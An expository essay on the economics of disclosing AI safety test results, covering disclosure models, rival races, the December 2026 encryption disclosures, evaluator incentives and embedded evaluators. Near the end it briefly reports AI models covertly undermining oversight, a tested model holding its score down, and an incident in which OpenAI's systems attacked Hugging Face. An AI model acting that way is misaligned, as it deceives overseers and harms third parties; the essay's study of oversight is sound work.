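A developer with a level 4 system does slightly better by staying silent, since the regulator then rates the system 3.92, and a developer with a level 5 system gains more than a full point. Developers that really have no results lose out, because their systems average 3 but the regulator rates them 3.92 too.

Silence becomes more damaging as testing becomes more common. With a fifth of developers untested, 62% of the silent ones are hiding a result. If half were untested, developers at levels 4 and 5 would still hide their results, but only 29% of silent developers would be hiding one, and the regulator's estimate would be 3.43. A missing test result is therefore weaker evidence of concealment in a young industry with few established tests than it would be once every serious company runs the test.

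In this example, developers do better by testing than by avoiding tests to keep their ignorance genuine. When a fifth of developers are untested, one that tests and publishes only favourable results can expect an average estimate of 2.77, compared with 3.92 for one that never tests. Testing may produce a good result, and the developer can withhold a bad one. Avoiding the test is better only if knowing the result is itself a disadvantage, for example because staff may leak it or the law requires the company to report it.

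### When readers process reports badly

The models so far assume that the regulator and investors read every published result perfectly. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) instead assume that investors read a firm's report with some error. They show that firms may then disclose more rather than less, and that all of them may disclose even when disclosure is costly.

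A crude version of the five-level example shows why. Suppose the cost is still 1.2 and three quarters of the weight in the official estimate comes from people who notice only whether a developer has published results. If all developers publish, these people assume the average level, 3, while careful readers learn the true level. A level-5 developer that publishes gets an estimate of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 and loses 3.5 + 1.2 = 4.7. If it stayed silent, everyone would assume level 5 and it would lose 5. It therefore publishes its bad result, because the people who notice only that it published lower the estimate.

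When costs are too high for full disclosure, the model generally has two equilibria. Higher costs reduce disclosure in the equilibrium with less of it, as one would expect, but increase disclosure in the other. The firm on the borderline must gain enough from disclosing to cover the cost. In the equilibrium with more disclosure, that gain grows as the silent group shrinks, because silence then marks a firm as one of the very worst. A higher cost therefore requires a smaller silent group.

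Bertomeu and colleagues apply this to ratings of companies' environmental and social performance, which many firms buy even though critics call them expensive and unreliable. A firm without a rating looks worse than one with a poor rating that readers barely understand. The same could happen with safety reports on AI models. If every developer published a long report because not having one would look bad, the number of reports would be a poor measure of how much anyone had learned from them.

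### Gaps in a model report

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a public document called a model card or system card. If a test is not mentioned there, the developer may have run it and left it out, or may never have run it. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the document alone.

The regulator may have information that the public version omits. Charnock and colleagues distinguish such public documents from the private periodic reports that newer rules in California, New York and the European Union call for. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a similar division. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive the results of safety tests, whether run by the developer or outsiders, but only governments would receive details of current and planned training. Under such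 an arrangement, investors should be careful about drawing conclusions from what the public report omits, and the regulator has less reason to guess.

Even disclosed results can mislead. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but only because they know how many facts the seller had to choose from.

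Suppose a high-type system gives a reassuring result on any one safety test with probability 0.3 and a low-type system with probability 0.8, and that the tests are independent. The developer publishes three reassuring results. From the prior of 0.2, the belief that its system is high type should move to very different places:

| How the three results came about | Belief μ |
|---|---|
| The developer ran three tests | 0.01 |
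| It ran ten tests and had room to report only three | 0.13 |
| It ran ten tests, could have reported them all, and left out seven | 0.99 |

In the last case the seven missing results must all be alarming, since the developer would have published any reassuring ones. The regulator would impose strict rules, because μ is well above the threshold of 0.286. Real tests overlap, so the beliefs would be less extreme in practice, but their order would be the same. Readers need to know how many tests were run to interpret the results in a report.

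Milgrom notes that the full-disclosure result assumes the reader can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." An outsider can't verify such a statement from an AI developer. Someone with access to the company's internal records might be able to, and staff could contradict a false statement. A signed list of every test the developer ran, with a reason for each result left out, would at least replace a vague omission with a claim that somebody could later disprove.

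Without such a list, a sceptical reader can still rank the gaps by how suspicious they are. The most suspicious gap is a test that the developer reported for its previous model but not for the new one, since it evidently knows how to run the test and once thought the result fit to publish. The developer may have dropped the test because the model reached the maximum score, but it could easily say so. Omitting a test that most competitors report is nearly as suspicious, unless the test is expensive or the company is small. An omission is less suspicious where publishing the result could help someone build a weapon, although a regulator can ask for those results in private. The absence of a new test that few people know how to run is the weakest evidence.

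### How people interpret what they aren't told

Unravelling assumes that readers are very capable. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary users cope with partial evidence about AI products. In the experiment, 330 people recruited online each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad systems, or "lemons", which were right 15% of the time, while good systems were right 90% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

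Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, so any system with a low score was a lemon. A smaller group of 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system, and they also saw a data-quality score that let them identify the good system with certainty.

The accuracy scores didn't change how often people used the AI systems, but they helped people choose better ones. Earnings per ten decisions rose by 36.4 coins with three lemons in the pool and by 23.8 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8.0 coins and not statistically significant. In that pool, three of the four systems with high scores were lemons, and participants would have done better, on average, to ignore the AI systems.

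Even with complete information, which let them identify the good system, people handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Those who saw no scores used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates of how many lemons there were.

The results show that an incomplete measure can be worth publishing, provided that bad products don't dominate the market. But the experimenters decided what each group would see, so no seller chose to stay silent, and the results don't show whether people would have become suspicious of a developer that withheld its score. In their review of earlier work, Erlei and colleagues note that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily while makers of unhealthy ones often don't, which suggests that unravelling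 stops early in at least some real markets.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied silence in a laboratory game where a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback.

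The senders' accuracy makes the receivers' mistake more serious, because a company that correctly expects lenient readers will hide more. In the five-level example with free disclosure, suppose 60% of the weight in the estimate comes from people who think silence means nothing and keep their estimate at 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 then stay silent. The sceptics correctly infer an average of 4.5, but the overall estimate after silence is only 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.6. Developers at levels 1 to 3 still publish, so most developers appear open while only the hazardous systems are missing from the record.

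Feedback is the remedy that worked in the laboratory, but regulators may get little of it, because they see only a handful of major models a year and seldom find out what an unpublished result would have shown. A regulator could create its own feedback by demanding the results missing from a random sample of past reports and comparing them with what it had assumed.

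## Safety warnings that competitors also read

Rivals read what a developer publishes about its system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that such abilities often go with high general capability. Competitors who see the test results could therefore learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

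In the running example, a high type with verifiable evidence earns 3 by publishing it. Suppose a rival responds by speeding up its own research, which lowers the high type's payoff by 2. Publishing then earns the high type 1, less than the 1.2 it earns when nobody publishes, so silence by every developer becomes an equilibrium and the regulator's expected loss returns to 2.0. Publishing also remains an equilibrium, because a silent high type would earn 0 if observers took it for a low type. If the rival's response lowers the high type's payoff by more than 3, no high type publishes.

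Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, adds a reason for a laboratory to disclose proof of a hazard. The proof lets other people protect themselves, which the laboratory may want even if its warning also spurs on a rival.

### The laboratory, the defenders and the rival

In Ding's model, a laboratory tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous ability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning past a certain technical milestone. Only a laboratory with proof can publish a warning, so every warning is true, but it can also choose to stay silent. The warning doesn't mention the laboratory's progress, but readers can guess at it because advanced projects find dangerous abilities more often. In a numerical example, 20% of tests find proof of a dangerous ability. Of the laboratories with proof, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it.

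After a warning, outside defenders patch their software or take other precautions. The laboratory's *reporting return*, b, is what it gains from these precautions plus any reward for reporting, such as a subsidy. (This b is unrelated to the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model.) Preparing a warning costs the laboratory k, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H = 3 and a less advanced one loses K_L = 1, because the advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable.

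The rival sees whether there is a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. If it speeds up, it gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It also loses 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because rushing is then more dangerous. After a warning, the rival therefore speeds up only if 10μ ≥ 6, where μ is the probability it assigns to the laboratory being advanced, so its threshold, u, is 0.6. Without a warning, it keeps to its planned pace.

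### Why the rival responds at random

Let x be the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced laboratory reports its finding if k is below b − 3x, and a less advanced one if k is below b − x. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often whenever the rival might speed up. With b = 4, neither of the rival's simple responses can last:

| Rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories reporting | Others reporting | Belief μ after a warning | What the rival then prefers |
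|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.70 | Speeding up |
| Always | 8.3% | 25.0% | 0.44 | Its planned pace |
| 60.6% of the time | 18.2% | 28.3% | 0.60 | Neither |

If the rival never responded, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, and a warning would suggest so much progress that the rival should respond. If it always responded, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. In equilibrium, the odds that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory must equal the rival's threshold odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5:

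0.7(b − 3x) = 1.5 × 0.3(b − x), which gives x = b/6.6.

A laboratory whose report would cost 3 therefore publishes only if it is less advanced, even though an advanced laboratory would have the same proof. The rival fully believes the warning but gives less weight to what it implies about the laboratory's progress. Once b reaches 6.6, reporting is so rewarding that the rival speeds up after every warning.

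When b is no more than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because every laboratory expects its rival to treat a warning as a sign of an advanced project and respond by chasing. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out this equilibrium, but criterion D1 does. Less advanced laboratories lose less from being chased, so under D1 the rival would attribute an unexpected warning to one of them and would not chase.

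### What a larger subsidy does

Suppose a subsidy raises b from 4 to 5. If the rival's behaviour didn't change, the share of advanced laboratories reporting would rise from 18.2% to 26.5%, and the share of others from 28.3% to 36.6%. The first increase is proportionally larger, so μ would rise to 0.63 and the rival would want to speed up after every warning. Instead, it speeds up after 75.8% of warnings, which keeps some advanced laboratories silent and returns μ to 0.6. The number of warnings and the chance that the rival speeds up after each one both rise by a quarter, so it speeds up 56% more often overall.

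An official who checked the warnings' accuracy and the mix of laboratories issuing them would see no change. Ding shows that μ stays exactly constant only if all rivals have the same threshold. If some rivals can speed up more cheaply than others, a subsidy raises μ somewhat, but warnings and pursuit both still increase.

### When warnings make accidents less likely

In the example, defenders who receive a warning cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up when there is a hazard raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as the rival speeds up in response to fewer than three quarters of them.

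| Reporting return b | Of which subsidy | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 4.95 | 4.2 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate subsidy works best, and a large one makes warnings harmful. But all these effects are small. The probability of an accident is 3.6% without warnings, and even the best subsidy removes only about a hundredth of that risk.

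Ding also proves that warnings without a subsidy always lower the risk. Such a warning benefits the laboratory only by reducing the chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory must spend money to prepare the warning and may lose part of its lead, so it warns only if it expects the precautions to reduce the risk by more than a faster rival would increase it. Because the same accident threatens everyone, a warning that makes the laboratory safer also makes others safer.

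This proof assumes that laboratories judge the risks correctly and get nothing else from a warning. Publicity rewards a laboratory for warning, as a subsidy would. If Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview attracted customers, as Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" implied, the company's willingness to warn doesn't prove that the warning made anyone safer. The proof also fails if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while speeding up a race that endangers other people.

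Nobody has measured how often rivals respond to such warnings. OpenAI expanded its restricted access programme for cyber defenders a week after the Mythos announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders more access isn't the same as rushing research. Anthropic had also published benchmark results alongside its warning, so rivals could infer its progress from more than the hazard. Ding has better evidence of a race from mathematics, where OpenAI has said it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

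### A confidential channel

Suppose the laboratory can also report to defenders without the rival finding out. Fewer defenders receive this report, so it cuts the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory now gains 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival speeds up in response. If the rival sped up after more than 0.25/3 = 8.3% of public warnings, all advanced laboratories would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to respond to the public warnings that remained. If it sped up less often, all advanced laboratories would go public, and the rival would want to speed up every time. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, less advanced ones all report in public,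 and μ after a public warning is still 0.6.

The first and third rows below are Ding's results, and the others follow from the same numbers.

| How laboratories can report | Share of findings reported | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public only | 21.2% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| In confidence only | 31.3% | No public warnings | −0.125 |
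| Either way | 31.7% | 8.3% | −0.159 |
| Must publish every finding | 100% | 100% | +0.200 |
| Must report every finding in confidence | 100% | No public warnings | −0.400 |

A duty to publish gives the worst result because it ends the selective publication that made rivals cautious. A published finding would then come from an advanced laboratory with probability 0.7, so the rival would always speed up. In this example, the rival's pursuit adds more risk than precautions remove. If pursuit added less than 3 points, a duty to publish would reduce the risk. The confidential options work only if the rival doesn't see the report, which is difficult to ensure if many defenders need to act on it.

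### When news of progress deters rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If an advanced laboratory's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have an extra reason to warn.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can prove it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how, as a drug company does by publishing audited trial results. A rival with no breakthrough then reduces its effort, but a rival that has already made one works harder because it learns that the two are level. Firms therefore reveal success immediately only when research is so difficult that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, they never reveal it. At intermediate difficulty, each would rather wait for the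 other to reveal first.

In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Zhang (2024) found that drug companies invested less in a therapeutic area after strong rivals disclosed that they had begun early trials there, and more after weak rivals did. This suggests that the same announcement could deter a small AI company and spur on a leading one.

Rivals may cut back on safety as well as work faster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that each divide their effort between safety and performance. The states' enmity is the share of the prize that one loses if the other wins safely. If the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of using the technology without disaster is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader 0.45 ahead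 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

Making capabilities public therefore reduces the danger when the states turn out to be far apart and increases it when they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer on average than private information, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. Their safest case is one in which states don't know even their own capability.

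Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast was cheap talk, but it supported American fears of being far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, was verifiable evidence of a narrow lead, and the United States responded by speeding up its delayed satellite programme. These cases show that false and true claims can both intensify a race, but they don't test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

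### The encryption disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses their unreleased models had found in encryption partly in confidence and partly in public, telling the American government first. On December 2, three agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, separately told operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In that notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models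 Found Have Always* (2026).

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that the discoveries were theirs. They did not name the algorithms either and withheld the exact dates of discovery.

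Whitehouse's confirmation gave the public stronger evidence than the companies' statement, because his agency doesn't profit from a reputation for powerful models. His confirmation made a bluff unlikely, though he didn't say whether British experts had reproduced the result.

Rivals learned from the statement despite its careful wording. It omitted the dates, which would have shown which company was ahead and by how much, the kind of information about progress that matters in Ding's model. But it revealed that the task was feasible and that two companies had managed it separately, so the two were probably close to each other in this field. Close rivals compete hardest in Kocourek's model and in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Foreign laboratories and hostile governments could also read the statement.

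Organisations that rely on encryption had to interpret conflicting actions. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum encryption in several years' time, then brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. A company that knew the weaknesses were minor would have less reason to take such a costly step. But Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The companies said that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. This suggests that the problem lies in the older methods those standards replace, though it doesn't show which ones.

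Investors couldn't tell either, because the statement left unclear whether the weaknesses extended to elliptic curves, an older kind of mathematics that bitcoin relies on. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

### What confidentiality costs the public

Organisations that don't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of solid information led to panic, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he thinks NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. An agency that breaks codes may gain from keeping a weakness secret, so its silence is a poor guide to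 what the public needs to know.

Ding's model leaves out one case for secrecy because it doesn't include criminals or spies. Software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and naming the weak algorithm could help attackers throughout that time. This justifies withholding the methods more clearly than withholding the name, because knowing the name would also help defenders set priorities.

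Confidential reporting can also hurt the developer. Soghoian says that, according to Reuters, the NSA has already imposed a shutdown of AI cryptography research on the laboratories. Whatever the merits of that decision, a company that expects the same treatment has a reason to delay its report, or not to look for weaknesses at all.

Secrecy between rivals also makes it harder for them to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is high enough, each firm may hold back as long as the other does. This is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead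 before its rival can respond. Confidential reports could avoid this problem if whoever receives them can assure each firm that the other is keeping to the agreed pace.

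## Independent evaluation: accuracy, choice of test and who pays

A developer that wants to look harmless can't easily prove that its system lacks a dangerous ability, so a regulator can ask an outsider to test for it. How much the regulator learns depends on how often the test is right, who chose it, and what the outsider would lose by reporting bad news.

### What a test does to beliefs

Suppose a test flags 90% of high-type systems and 5% of low-type ones. Of 100 systems in the running example, 20 are high types. The test flags 18 of these and 4 of the 80 low types, so the regulator believes a flagged system is a high type with probability 18/22, or 0.82. Only 2 of the 78 systems that pass are high types, so the probability after a pass is 2/78, or 0.026.

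The regulator then puts strict rules on the flagged systems and light rules on the rest. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.02 for the hazards it misses plus 4 × 0.04 for the false alarms, or 0.36. The loss was 2.0 without the test, so the test is worth 1.64, or $164 million.

Detecting 90% of high types takes skill. Testers have to draw out the best performance a model is capable of, which they call *elicitation*. This requires good instructions, tools, time and often a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testers with poor software may therefore miss an ability that a criminal with good software would find.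 A tested party can also hold its score down. Suppose that for such reasons a test detects only half of high types:

| | No test | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems flagged | – | 22% | 14% |
| Belief after a flag | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Belief after a pass | – | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Regulator's expected loss | 2.0 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Developer's average payoff | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

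The regulator's loss more than triples, but an official who judged the test by how often its flags were right would hardly notice the difference, because that rate barely changes. False alarms do less harm in this example. If the better test flagged 20% of low types instead of 5%, the loss would rise only to 0.84.

Running the weak test twice would cut the loss to 0.81 if the errors in the two runs were independent. But two teams with the same poor tools will tend to miss the same systems, so a second test may add little.

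Weak elicitation matters more when the regulator is already worried. At a prior of 0.5, the regulator sets strict rules by default. A pass on the weak test lowers its belief that the developer is a high type only to 0.34, still above the 0.286 threshold for strict rules, so the test is useless because the rules stay strict whatever the result. If the regulator wrongly thought that the test detected 90% of high types, it would relax the rules after a pass, and its expected loss would be 2.6, compared with 2.0 without the test.

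### When the developer chooses the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks which test an interested party would choose if it had to reveal the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) retells the paper's example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. One defendant in three is guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and just under half the time when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts almost two thirds of defendants. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works but still does best to convict whenever it points to guilt, because guilt is then slightly more likely than innocence.

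A developer facing a prior of 0.5 is in the prosecutor's position. Whatever test it picks, the beliefs that follow must average 0.5, a condition that Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, call Bayes plausibility. The market pays in proportion to belief, so the developer's average market gain is 3 under any test, and the choice of test affects only how often it faces strict rules. It wants as many systems as possible to pass, but the rules become light only if the belief after a pass is no higher than 2/7. Its best test therefore passes every low type and adds high types until that limit is reached, at 40% of them:

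(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2/0.7 = 2/7.

Seventy per cent of systems now escape strict rules. At exactly 2/7 the regulator is indifferent, and in the model it then chooses the option the developer prefers. A cautious developer could pass 39% instead to avoid the tie.

| Test, at a prior of 0.5 | Systems under light rules | Belief after a pass | Regulator's expected loss | Developer's average payoff |
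|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 2.0 | 0 |
| Flags 50% of high types, 5% of low | 0% | 0.34 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Developer's choice: flags 60% of high types, no low | 70% | 0.29 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Flags 90% of high types, 5% of low | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Perfect | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The test the developer chooses leaves the regulator no better off than having no test, even though the regulator understands the test and responds sensibly. The test also looks respectable because it never flags a harmless system.

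To find the best test for the developer, we can plot the developer's payoff against the regulator's belief and stretch a string over the top of the graph. The string's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff any test can give the developer. At a prior of 0.5, the string has a height of 2.1 and runs above the graph, from the peak at 2/7 to the payoff of 3 at certainty. At a prior of 0.2, the string lies on the graph, so the developer can't gain from any test and would choose one that reveals nothing.

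### Commitment, and why the regulator should set the test

These results assume *commitment*, which means that the developer chooses the test before it knows the result, tells the regulator how the test works, and can't hide or change the result. Dughmi and Xu describe cheap talk as the same situation without commitment.

A developer would be tempted to break its commitment. A flag from its preferred test earns it 3 and a pass only 1.7, so it would turn passes into flags if it could rewrite results. With a market gain of 2 instead of 6, a flag would earn −1 and a pass 0.6, so it would turn flags into passes. In defence of assuming commitment, Dughmi and Xu mention that a sender in a long relationship may stick to its policy to protect its credibility. But developers also usually test their systems in private first, and a developer that already knows its system's capabilities can choose an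 outside test accordingly.

The regulator can do much better by setting the terms. At a prior of 0.5, the developer earns nothing without a test and 1.5 with a perfect one, so it would accept a perfect test if the regulator refused to relax the rules for anything less. The regulator could also let the developer design the test, but announce that it will relax the rules only if a pass brings its belief down to 0.1. The developer would then choose a test that flags 89% of high types, which cuts the regulator's loss to 0.56. This works only if the regulator keeps its word, and it would be tempted to accept a slightly weaker test once the result was in. At a prior of 0.2 the threat wouldn't work, since rules are light anyway, and only a legal duty would make the developer take the test.

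### What evaluators gain from a pass

Suppose the evaluator might shade its findings to please the developer. Let h be the chance that it reports the 90% test honestly, and assume that otherwise it passes every system. At a prior of 0.5, a pass leads to light rules only if

(1 − 0.9h) / (1 − 0.05h) ≤ 0.4, which means h ≥ 0.68.

If the regulator trusts the evaluator less than that, passing even an excellent test has no effect. This is true even when the evaluator is honest, because a regulator that can't observe the evaluation process will judge the evaluator by its incentives.

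Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows how a certifier can profit from revealing almost nothing. In the example with five levels of hazard from the discussion of unravelling, suppose developers can't publish proof themselves, and a single certifier gives the same certificate to every developer that pays. If the regulator assumes level 5 for developers without a certificate and the average level, 3, for those with one, every developer will pay up to 2 to be certified. If the certifier instead revealed each developer's level for a single fee, the more hazardous developers would stay away, and it could collect at most 0.9 per developer, averaged over all developers. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

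Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro are less hopeful about competition in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, a company that wants to sell bonds sees an agency's rating before deciding whether to buy it. Agencies inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value and when being caught would do little damage to the agency's reputation. More agencies can make matters worse, because a company that dislikes one rating can shop for another. In the running example, a high-type developer has a 10% chance of passing a test with 90% detection. If it commissions three such tests whose results are independent, and publishes only a pass, it has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. With ten tests, the chance is 65%.

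Lizzeri assumes that all buyers are sophisticated, while Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro allow for trusting buyers and for ratings that are never published. Their model suggests two remedies: paying the agency before it gives its rating and publishing every rating it produces. Both would be easy to include in contracts with AI evaluators.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the best evidence on evaluators' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

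For these plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, and at least 52 of those 93 were over the limit, because the 7 reported violations could include at most 7 of the 59 real ones. A pass therefore lowered the probability of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

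Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the change in incentives mattered, not just the choice of auditors. In response, the plants cut emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The analogy with AI is also loose. Gujarat had a numerical emissions limit, instruments to measure emissions, and plenty of interchangeable auditors to assign at random. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and two honest teams may get different results because one has better tools or is better at eliciting a model's capabilities. Dishonest evaluations may therefore be harder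 to expose than false emissions reports, which an engineer can check by repeating the reading.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, argues against this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. It also says that testing the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

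In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks.

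OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of their terms and states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Even so, the terms are less restrictive than those OpenAI offered outside testers a year earlier, when it published contract extracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

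| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Outside testers at OpenAI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards |
| Payment | None; METR has accepted free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI offers it to all, and some decline |
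| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI must approve the text |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto findings | Transluce controls the text, but may not publish results on internal-only models | Only after written approval |

OpenAI limits what outside evaluators can choose to test. For METR's first assessment at the company, OpenAI picked one large training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A developer that controls the scope can get a favourable result without rigging the test, by directing evaluators to areas where it expects one. Apollo's work at OpenAI is broader and covers four subjects: whether training rewards models for undermining oversight,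 whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would detect it in the models' reasoning.

Assessors also have limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm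 something.

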